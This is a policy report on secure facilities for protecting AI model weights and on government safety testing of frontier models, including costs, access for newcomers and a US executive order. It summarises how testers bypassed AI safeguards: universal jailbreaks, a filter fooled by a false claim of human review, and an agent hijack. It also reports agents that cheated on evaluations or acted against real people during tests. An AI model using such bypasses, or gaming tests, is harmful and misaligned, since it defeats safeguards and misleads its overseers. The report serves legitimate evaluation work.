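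The biggest training runs may not fit in one building. Some companies connect several data centers with dedicated fiber to train one model, but the SL5 draft forbids direct network links between weight enclaves. Any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. The draft speculates that sites could train a model together by exchanging updates by drive once a day. It also raises the question of whether long-distance links can be secured well enough to relax the rule. A newcomer is less likely than a leading company to need several sites, so this restriction might matter less to it than the rules on code.

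An inference facility therefore doesn't protect weights during training. Larch's weights were exposed on rented chips for months before they reached the government's building, and a thief could have taken them at any point in that time. For a developer like Reflection AI, which publishes its weights soon after training, that is nearly the whole period in which the weights need protection.

### From a study to a full facility

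When Nevo wrote the IFP essay on reaching SL5, no existing facility or plan allowed full use of frontier models while defending them against the most capable states. Nevo thinks the United States is unlikely to get such a data center without government support, and proposes working toward one in stages.

CAISI, the Department of Defense and the Department of Energy would first conduct a feasibility study. They would look at whether existing government and commercial buildings could be converted, what a new building would require, which laws would permit the facility and who should operate it.

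Next, the Defense or Energy Department would build or pay for the small pilot facilities for inference. These would test individual security measures, train staff and expose design problems while mistakes still had fairly minor consequences. They would also do real work for government clients and, in an emergency, house models that turned out after training to need stronger protection. A new developer with an unexpectedly dangerous model might get access that way, but the essay does not otherwise offer the pilots to small developers.

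If the pilots succeeded, the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would lead the construction of full SL5 facilities, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the facilities and private partners would help run them, much as contractors operate the Department of Energy's national laboratories. AI developers, chipmakers, cloud companies and builders would take part. Only vetted people who needed to be there could enter.

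The order makes sense, since the pilots would settle many questions about buildings, staff and one-way links before anyone took on training. But they would reveal little about screening training data or moving checkpoints, so going from a small inference site to a full facility would still be a big step. And if the government waits for the pilots before telling chipmakers what it needs, the first large facilities may open with chips that lack the right protections.

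The separate IFP proposal from early 2025 would reward security with faster permits and energy financing, which could produce secure training sites without the government hosting anyone. The rewards would apply to clusters in "special compute zones". Each cluster would be at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times larger than the biggest at the time. Both the companies that built the clusters and those that used them would have to invest in defenses against the most sophisticated attackers. Electricity is only around 5% of the cost of an AI data center, but companies cannot build without it and may wait years for a connection, so faster access could persuade them to accept expensive security requirements.

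The government would provide some services to the zones in kind. The Departments of Energy and Defense could help design the sites, intelligence agencies could screen staff and track equipment shipments, and government hackers could test the defenses. A company would still operate its own data center and hold its own keys, which would avoid many of the restrictions Larch faced.

However, the essay focuses on leading AI and computing firms, and few newcomers could use 5 gigawatts. Newcomers would benefit only if a cloud company in a zone rented them part of its cluster and gave small tenants the same protection. A government could make this a condition of the permits.

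### What governments run today

None of these proposals or standards names a government that offers secure hosting to new private AI developers for their own commercial work. Governments do run secure computing for their own work, and some of it includes private companies' models.

The closest example is at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. An OpenAI representative had brought the weights there in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort, according to an article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. This shows that a company can deliver its weights to a government facility and that the facility can run them. But OpenAI was already an established developer, and Venado's users are researchers at the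 US nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI's ordinary customers cannot send questions to Venado, so the laboratory avoids the hardest part of commercial hosting, which is taking questions from outsiders and sending back answers.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons, opened a secure cloud with Amazon in June 2026. According to NNSA (2026), it is the first cloud with agency-wide authorization to process secret nuclear weapons data. It connects the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites, and staff use it for engineering, simulation and data analysis. Amazon supplies the cloud to the government, and a new AI developer can't rent space in it to train a model or serve the public. But the project shows that a government can get a secure cloud by working with a commercial provider instead of building everything itself.

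Work on common standards has started. At a July 2026 workshop run by NIST (2026), speakers presented the SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for the security of AI data centers. The SL3 standard might help new developers first, because more operators could meet it and a small developer could ask any public or private host for evidence of compliance.

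## How does free government testing work, and who gets it?

A government can supply testing more easily than hosting, because testers can query a model remotely while the weights stay with the developer. AISI began testing unreleased models in the winter of 2023–24, and CAISI does similar work in the United States. Most developers that have announced agreements with them are large.

### Signing up

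Developers can refuse to take part, because AISI has no power to compel access and CAISI relies on voluntary agreements. The US government signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, before CAISI got its present role. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the two older agreements were continuing on updated terms. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and support testing in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part. By late October 2026, after these agreements were made, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

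*Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), describes a research partnership with Google DeepMind and wider UK government agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere, all of which include a commitment to work with AISI. Microsoft followed in May 2026.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since one model can go through several evaluations.

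### What the testers receive

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the AI Security Institute says that a good test requires access to both the version of the model that the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which follows instructions without refusing dangerous ones. Comparing the two shows how much the safeguards block.

AISI also asks to switch on and off the developer's other protections, such as filters that scan questions and answers, so that testers can see which ones stop an attack. Finally, it asks for a way to retrain the model on examples it chooses. A little retraining can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, and this kind of test matters most for open-weight models.

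Both AISI and the developer have secrets to protect. AISI wants a guarantee that the developer won't record the test, because recorded questions could end up in the next model's training data. It also avoids revealing its full methods to the companies it tests. To protect the developer, AISI gives each company and test a code name and lets only listed staff see the details. It has tightened its testing environment further since an incident in July 2026, when AI agents under test acted against real people and organizations.

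### How a test runs

In 2024, AISI's tests covered four areas: help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks; effects on society, such as manipulation of people's beliefs; the ability to act without human oversight; and the strength of safeguards. CAISI focuses on abilities that matter for national security.

The cheapest method is to ask the model a long list of questions and have another model grade the answers using expert-written marking instructions. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a multi-step task, often to find a hidden piece of text inside a computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. The most laborious method is a trial with human subjects, some of whom use the model while others have only existing tools such as internet search. Governments most want to know whether the model would make an attacker more capable, and such a trial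 comes closest to answering that.

AISI could not run all of this on every model before release, so it was trying out a three-tier system in which worrying results at one tier trigger the next.

| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| 2 | Methods tailored to the model, new attacks and some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
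| 3 | Full expert red teaming and sometimes trials with human subjects | Several weeks |

The system saves effort only if the first tier rarely misses a dangerous model. AISI called this an open scientific question and said automated tests alone should not support strong claims.

To save time, AISI sets out its methods and comparisons and drafts its report before the model arrives. This also makes the results more trustworthy, because testers who have committed to an analysis cannot switch to a more convenient one afterward.

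Developers often change a model until shortly before release, so testers may examine a version that nobody will use. In the spring of 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. It allowed up to 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words, per attempt. AISI reported that the model completed one range but got stuck in the other, called Cooling Tower. AISI then received a newer version, which completed both, so anyone relying on the first result would have underestimated the model.

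The amount of computing power that testers allow also affects the result. The first version of Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more computing power. A low score from a test with a low limit may therefore reflect the limit as much as the model's ability.

### What it costs the developer

Neither NIST's announcement nor AISI's account of its procedure mentions a fee. Developers contribute staff time, though neither document specifies how much. AISI wants regular technical discussions before and during the test with the employees most experienced in evaluating the model. It also asks for the results of the company's own tests.

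Suppose this takes two engineers half their time for six weeks. For Larch, the hypothetical company of 80 people, that would be a little over 1% of its total working time over that period. But Larch may have only two or three people who know the model well enough, and it would need them most in the weeks before release. It might also have to produce a helpful-only version that it has no other use for. A large company probably already has such a version and a team that deals with outside testers.

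The developer also gives up some secrecy. Companies that join the newest US testing program may face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What the developer gets back

The most useful result for a developer is a weakness it can fix. Beaumont reports that AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards in 2025 revealed dozens of such weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's refusals across many different requests.

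The companies published some details that September. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a method for hijacking the agent could take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said government testers had got past one of its filters by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the conversation, a flaw it then patched. The testers also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them, and Anthropic responded by redesigning its safeguards instead of blocking only that trick.

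These accounts come from the companies, which had good reason to describe problems they had solved and didn't say how many of the dozens of weaknesses remain. New attacks also keep appearing. In February 2026, AISI published an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Still, outsiders found serious flaws that the large security teams at OpenAI and Anthropic had missed. A newcomer with a smaller team would probably have more flaws to find.

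A model that passes testing does not receive a certificate. AISI thought the science was too immature for anyone to say confidently that a model is safe, and developers do not have to delay a release because of its findings or CAISI's.

### A hard test: Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range for testing hacking, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security controls than earlier ranges. The designers planted no way in, so a model has to find unintended weaknesses. AISI consulted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre when building its newer ranges.

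OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

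Twelve runs are enough to show a large difference between the old model and the new ones, but too few to measure the success rate precisely. A model with a 90% success rate would succeed in all 12 runs about 28% of the time. The conditions also favored the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and AISI had turned off the safeguards that restrict the public version.

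Despite those limits, the test gave people outside OpenAI useful information. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defenses now. A hospital, for example, can act on that warning without dealing with OpenAI.

AISI publishes only some of its findings about individual models. In late 2024, it issued joint reports with its US counterpart on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A year later, it published a report on trends across two years of testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the early US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research altogether by November 2026.

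### Executive order 14409

In June 2026, President Trump set up another route to government testing in the United States. Executive order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for the hacking abilities of AI models. The benchmark is to include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

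The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government can then choose those partners together, so that organizations such as power companies can strengthen their defenses before the public gets the model.

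The 30-day length was a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days would be enough for AISI's first two tiers, but a model that went through all three in sequence would probably need longer.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* points out that the order concerns only cybersecurity. A model that is good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would therefore not qualify under the order's test, though CAISI's agreements could still cover it.

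The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Most of what is known comes from people who attended White House briefings on August 4. They told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

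These conditions would be harder on a newcomer than on OpenAI. A large company can keep selling its existing models for a month while the government examines the next one, but a company with a single unreleased model would have nothing to sell, and its researchers would have limited use of the model they are trying to improve. It may also lack a high-security environment. If the government expects developers to provide their own, newcomers might need something like the secure hosting described in the previous section before they could get the free test.

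### Who is left out

Free testing goes to large companies largely because of the selection rules. By its own account, AISI focused in 2024 on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models, and it treated the amount of computing power used in training as one sign of which systems those would be. A government that wants early warning of new dangers has good reason to start with these systems, because the most capable model is usually the first to show a new dangerous ability.

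The rule works badly for newcomers because a model somewhat behind the frontier can do what frontier models could do a few months earlier. In mid-2026, AISI found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A model that testers pass over in December may therefore have abilities that worried them in June, and its developer may have weaker safeguards than the company that first built a model with those abilities.

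Computing power is an even worse guide to the risk from specialized models. A model trained only on proteins can be small and cheap, be unable to hack or hold a conversation, and still help someone design something dangerous. AISI acknowledged in 2024 that its method could miss systems that pose risks. It has since begun to study specialized biological models, according to its blog, *Updates on AISI's work*.

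Few of the announced partners could be called newcomers. xAI, founded in 2023, is the youngest of CAISI's five partners, but it has had enormous funding. Cohere is much smaller than OpenAI or Google, but it was founded in 2019 and is backed by a government agreement. In February 2026, AISI announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, a young company that makes voice models, to study the security and social effects of that technology. These cases show that a company doesn't have to be very large to work with AISI, but none shows a small, recently founded developer of general-purpose models getting a full test before its first release.

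The US framework may widen the gap. Axios' sources said that companies with less advanced systems are likely to fall outside it. It also excludes open-weight models. Semafor reported that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions, but Fortune (2026) reported that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August meeting. Both reports could be right, because the companies Fortune described may be worth billions and small only compared with companies like Microsoft.

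In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). They argue that sharing the rules with only the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could entrench the biggest companies' models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

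Secrecy can deter newcomers that the rules would admit. People in the industry told Semafor that companies without a briefing might not volunteer for a review they know so little about. Larch could use the order's procedure to ask whether its model qualifies, but it couldn't work out the answer beforehand because the threshold is classified. Larch also couldn't tell from a simple "no" how close its model came to the threshold. Under the order, the government will share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials are free to explain more.

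A newcomer left out of testing avoids possible delays but may also lose customers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports a worry that buyers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The worry is plausible for banks and hospitals, which have to justify what they buy. Such a preference would be strange, because AISI itself holds that tests cannot certify safety, and a framework that reviews only closed models provides no evidence about how safe open ones are.

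The US framework offers developers of open-weight models no testing before they publish. Once a model is published, testers can download it without asking anyone, remove its safeguards and examine it for as long as they like. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models. Such tests inform governments and the public, but they come too late to help the developer decide whether to publish. Some companies that work with open weights told Nolan they weren't sure whether they could submit a model.

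In July 2026, NIST also launched a program that compares how well AI models perform, starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). It isn't an alternative to safety testing, because how well a model performs in genomics is a separate question from whether it would help someone make a pathogen.

### What anyone can use

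A new developer that cannot get a government test can still use the government's testing tools. AISI wrote its own tests in Inspect, a software framework it released publicly in 2024. Inspect gives a model questions or tasks, runs multi-turn conversations, connects the model to software tools when a task needs them, and can have a second model grade the results. AISI has also released dozens of ready-made tests, software for containing AI agents while they attempt risky tasks, and ControlArena, which is for experiments on controlling untrustworthy models.

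Newer tools deal with problems that used to need an experienced team. One, optstop, ends a test once the results are precise enough, so the developer doesn't pay for unnecessary runs. Another, Transect, helps people follow what an agent did during a long task. This matters because a developer that looks only at the final score may not notice that its model found the answer in a way the test wasn't supposed to allow. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

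AISI also publishes free research that helps newcomers, such as small companies planning to publish open-weight protein models. In October 2026, it reported that removing dangerous material from these models' training data, so that they never learn it, was an effective safeguard and did little damage to their other abilities, but that retraining could undo it.

With these tools, one capable engineer could probably build a respectable set of automated tests in a few weeks. They would test for much the same things as AISI's first tier, but four things would be missing.

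Fresh test questions matter most, since published ones may already be in models' training data. In October 2026, the data company Scale AI and CAISI presented DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly; the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even the questions they recognized as potentially dangerous. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) quotes a Scale executive on the need to withhold the data so that models are never exposed to it. A new developer can therefore benefit from such a test only if someone who has the questions agrees to run it.

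Newcomers also lack the government's secret knowledge of attack methods. The most extreme example is the order's classified benchmark, none of which they can copy.

Software also cannot replace skilled people. Inspect can run an attack that someone has already thought of, but CAISI found the weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent because people noticed two flaws and saw how to combine them. Gray Swan and Irregular sell this kind of work and have sold it to Reflection AI, so a new developer with money can buy some of what the government offers.

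Outsiders find a company's tests of itself less convincing than independent tests. An independent tester can choose which risks to examine and has no stake in the launch, while a company under pressure to release can stop looking once the results seem good enough. If the company published its Inspect code and full records, others could check what it did, but they could not see which tests it chose not to run.

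A government could fill part of this gap without giving every newcomer the treatment OpenAI gets. AISI's first tier of automated tests takes one to two weeks, so a small team that did nothing else could put 26 to 52 models a year through it, using secret questions. The team could pass worrying models on to the expert testers. Access to the experts would then depend more on a model's results and less on its developer's size or fame. But automated tests are the least accurate kind, and a reassuring result could do harm if a small company treated it as permission to release.

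## Is shared provision cheaper than each developer building its own?

Sharing saves money on testing because a good set of tests is expensive to create but fairly cheap to run on one more model. Whether shared hosting saves money is harder to judge. It does so only if enough developers use the facility and would otherwise have paid for similar protection themselves. Most newcomers probably would not have paid for it.

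### What governments spend on testing

AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the British government promised it a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, roughly a sixth of AISI's. Of that, $10 million comes from Congress and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The $10 million is a maximum, since the budget text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* provides "up to" that amount. One bill in the House would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, and a draft of a broader bill would authorize $100 million.

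Dividing these budgets by the amount of testing gives only a crude cost per model or evaluation. AISI tested more than 30 models in roughly its first two years, so at £66 million a year each would have cost up to £4.4 million, or about $6 million. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations in a little under two years, which at $15 million a year comes to around $700,000 each.

Neither figure is the price of a test, because AISI's money also pays for research, grants and policy work, and CAISI may evaluate the same model several times. The averages also don't show the cost of testing one more model once the staff and tests are in place, which matters most for newcomers. AISI would not need another £44 million to admit ten newcomers if it mostly ran its existing tests on them.

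More money may still buy better testing. Transformer notes that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. But CAISI does some of its testing in classified settings, so companies may not be allowed to publish everything it tells them.

### What it costs to run a test

In a hacking test, the model works through a task step by step, and every step uses tokens. For its March 2026 paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the security firm Irregular ran a similar experiment on its own tasks. AISI's attempts cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking puzzles would cost about $3,600 per model.

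Pushing a model to its limit costs far more. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. Going from 5% to about 10% takes an extra 2 million tokens per attempt, but going from 30% to about 35% takes an extra 50 million, and the next 5 points take another 100 million.

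Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Testers who stop early to save money may therefore miss the successes that matter.

Extra tokens help more on some kinds of task than others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the token budgets that published tests usually allow with larger ones, using six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five public benchmarks.

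| Type of task | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Command-line work (TerminalBench) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Expert-level mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
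| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual token budgets already capture most of the benefit on the two software benchmarks, so the small gains there don't mean that those tasks need few tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. The mathematics result is less certain than the others because it rests on 12 problems and varied widely between models. On AISI's hacking puzzles, which McFadyen and colleagues also analyzed, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

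AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an attack to see whether it succeeds. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an independent comparison, only partly supports this. On Cybench, a set of offensive hacking tasks, success rose with the budget, though by very different amounts for different models. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive work, a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement, even though defenders can also check some of their work. If AISI is broadly right, hacking tests will need the most computing. Tests for biological weapons will probably still depend more on expert staff, because a model that gives advice about a pathogen can't try the advice out.

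The length of a task helps predict its cost. AISI compared the time a skilled person would need for a task with the fewest tokens any model had used to complete it, across 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from the research organization METR. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. A week-long task takes billions. In AISI's fitted curves, doubling the length of a task raised the tokens needed by roughly 60% to 100%, with a lot of variation around the trend.

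The costliest attempts in the March study cost at most $1.20 per million tokens if they used their full token allowance. At $1 per million, a task that needs 2 billion tokens costs $2,000 per attempt, and five attempts at each of 20 such tasks cost $200,000. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it would be a noticeable expense for a company of 80 people. If the model runs on the developer's own chips during a government test, the developer bears much of this cost even though the test is free.

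Testers also have to keep using longer tasks as models improve. By one measure, the length of hacking task that the best models can reliably complete with 50 million tokens per attempt doubles every 40 to 50 days, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Falling prices per token and more efficient models will offset part of the added cost. AISI is also trying to use a model's results with a small token budget to predict its results with a large one, which would save money for everyone who runs such tests.

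For now, the expense of testing forces testers to choose between long attempts and many tasks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four AI agents five attempts at each problem, with a target of 100 million tokens per attempt. The study used only 14 problems to stay within its computing budget.

### Building tests once

Developers can share the cost of writing the tests, which doesn't recur with every model as the computing bill does. Somebody has to think of a realistic task, build the simulated network or write the questions, check that a solution exists and make sure a model can't pass by cheating. Long tasks are especially laborious because a person may need days to confirm that one works. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

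Neither AISI nor CAISI separately reports what its tests cost to build, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a private set of tests costs $5 million to create and $250,000 per model to run, including staff time. Ten developers that each build their own set and test one model spend $52.5 million in total. If they share one set, they spend $7.5 million. They also share the cost of adding new material as questions leak and models improve.

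Sharing also makes better use of specialists' time. If a company releases two models a year and each needs two weeks of the kind of testing an outside evaluator would do, its specialists have only four weeks of that work a year. The company can give them other jobs, but has to interrupt those jobs before each release. A shared team can move straight from one company's model to the next.

The actual saving is smaller than these numbers because a government test doesn't replace all of a developer's own testing. A developer wants to test its model repeatedly during training, while there is still time to change it, but AISI's tests come near the end. Free tools such as Inspect help with the earlier tests. Commercial testers like Irregular also spread the cost of their tests over several clients, so some of the saving is available without government involvement.

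### What secure hosting costs

Cost estimates for secure hosting are much scarcer and less detailed. Nevo's plan gives the only public figure for SL5 facilities, tens of billions of dollars, without a breakdown. There appears to be no public estimate for SL3 or SL4, or for bringing a single company up to SL5.

Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars is a poor guide to the cost of security, because much of the money would presumably go on buildings, power and chips that an ordinary data center also needs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modeled a 100-megawatt data center in the United States and found that a one-year delay would cost it more than $500 million, or more than 5% of its total value. That implies a total value of around $10 billion, so Nevo's figure might cover only a few data centers of that size. If security added 10% to the cost of a $20 billion project, the relevant figure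 for comparing shared and separate provision would be about $2 billion.

Estimates are lacking partly because experts disagree about what would need to be priced. *Implications of the AI security gap* quotes RAND's 2024 report on how widely its experts disagreed. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, in which case SL5 would be no more expensive than SL3. Others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states in a top-priority operation, which would make SL5 unachievable at any price.

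Many of the costs also never appear on an invoice. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues say in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company might have to limit remote work, travel and communication to protect its research discoveries and weights from highly capable states. If an engineer quits because of those limits, it costs the company a great deal, but accountants won't record the loss as security spending.

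IAPS points out that building security into a data center from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. This favors a new shared facility over having each company retrofit its own. It matters less for a new developer that rents its computing power, since it has no data center to convert.

### How many developers it takes

The real costs are unknown, but a simple rule shows when sharing would be cheaper. Let *F* be the fixed cost to each developer of building its own secure facility, *G* the fixed cost of one shared facility, and *d* the cost to each developer of delays and of adapting its work to the shared facility. These amounts cover only security and exclude chips and electricity, which developers need either way.

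If *n* developers build separately, they spend *nF* altogether. If they share, the total is *G* + *nd*. Sharing is cheaper when *nF* is greater than *G* + *nd*, which is the same as

*n* > *G* / (*F* − *d*)

provided that *F* is greater than *d*. Suppose the shared facility costs $1 billion, a separate one costs $200 million, and delay and adaptation cost each developer $50 million. Then *n* has to exceed 1,000 / 150, or 6.7, so it takes seven developers. Six would pay $1.2 billion separately and $1.3 billion together. Seven would pay $1.4 billion separately and $1.35 billion together.

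All of these figures are invented, and the answer is very sensitive to them.

| Assumption | Developers needed |
|---|---|
| Starting figures | 7 |
| Delay and adaptation cost $100 million each | 11 |
| Delay and adaptation cost $150 million each | 21 |
| A separate facility costs $400 million | 3 |
| A separate facility costs $50 million | Sharing is never cheaper |

The shared facility's cost will also grow with the number of developers using it, because each needs its own keys, isolated machines and staff to review its updates. If that adds $50 million per developer, the break-even point under the starting figures rises from seven developers to 11.

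Either seven or eleven would be a lot of newcomers. Even CAISI, which asks for much less than a secure host would, had only five announced partners by May 2026. This level of protection also makes sense only for developers that own something a foreign state would want to steal. Established companies could fill the remaining places, but many have their own large data centers and would lose more by moving.

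Applying the same rule to testing gives a very different result. Suppose a shared set of tests costs $8 million to build, because it has to work with every developer's model, while each developer could build a narrower set for $5 million. If adapting to the shared tests costs each developer $200,000, sharing is cheaper once at least two developers use them.

### What the newcomer would have done instead

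Without a shared facility, most newcomers would not build their own SL5 facility, though the break-even rule assumes that every developer would. A company worth $200 million will not spend that much on security, whatever the risk to other people. It will buy ordinary protection and accept the remaining risk. A shared facility therefore saves developers very little money, and the government's spending buys extra security.

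If each of the seven developers would otherwise have spent $10 million on security, the shared facility would save them at most $70 million and cost $1.35 billion. The net cost is $1.28 billion, or about $183 million per developer. Whether that is worth paying depends on how many thefts the facility prevents and how much harm they would have done. If it cuts each developer's chance of losing its weights by 20 percentage points, it prevents 1.4 thefts on average, at about $910 million each. That would be worth paying if a theft would cost society $10 billion, but not if it would cost $500 million.

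The government could also buy cheaper protection. If bringing each newcomer up to SL3 cost an extra $30 million and reduced the chance of theft by 12 percentage points, each theft prevented would cost $250 million. Moving from SL3 to the shared SL5 facility would cost another $153 million per developer and reduce the chance by only 8 more points, so each additional theft prevented would cost about $1.9 billion. The average cost across both steps would hide how expensive the second is. The second step might still be worth taking, because the thefts that SL3 fails to stop are mostly by foreign states, which could do the most with a stolen model.

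Hosting newcomers looks much cheaper if the government needs the facility anyway, as it would with Nevo's pilot sites. Once the building, guards and cleared staff are in place, the only added costs of admitting a small developer are the space, the extra staff time and the developer's own cost of adapting. If so, spare room in a facility built for defense could be good value with only one or two tenants, but a secure facility built mainly for newcomers is hard to justify by its savings.

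### Waiting for a place

Even a cheap shared service can be expensive for its users if they have to wait. Suppose a government testing team takes exactly two weeks per model, and so can handle 26 a year, and developers request tests at random times. The standard formula for such a queue gives an average wait of one week if 13 models arrive in a year, about four weeks if 21 arrive, and 12 weeks if 24 arrive. The team looks most efficient when it is almost fully booked, but that is also when it delays releases the most.

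Keeping some testers free would help avoid delays. This raises the shared cost but is probably worth it. Two extra testers might cost a government several hundred thousand dollars a year, while a 12-week delay could use up much of a small company's remaining cash.

Waiting for hosting is worse because a facility can't quickly add chips or cleared staff. Based on the Carnegie Endowment's figure, a developer whose model would use a tenth of a 100-megawatt data center loses roughly $50 million for each year it waits, if the loss from delay is proportional to size. That is as much as the example's whole allowance for delay and adaptation. The true loss could be higher because the figure is for the data center as an investment, and a new model usually loses value much faster than a building does.

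### Moving in and working more slowly

A developer using a shared facility would still have some security costs of its own. The design by Thiergart and colleagues allows researchers to work from offices elsewhere, but every connected office has to meet the same standard as the data center. Each link also needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. To put its researchers on the protected network, a newcomer would have to build a small secure site or move them to the government's site. Thiergart doubts that leading engineers would move to a data center in the desert.

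For chips that lack the right protections, the draft suggests restricting the software to a few combined operations checked for leaks, and it warns that this may make the system more complicated to build. That would be harder on a newcomer with a handful of engineers than on a large company, and the newcomer would also have to repeat some of the work whenever it changed its model's design.

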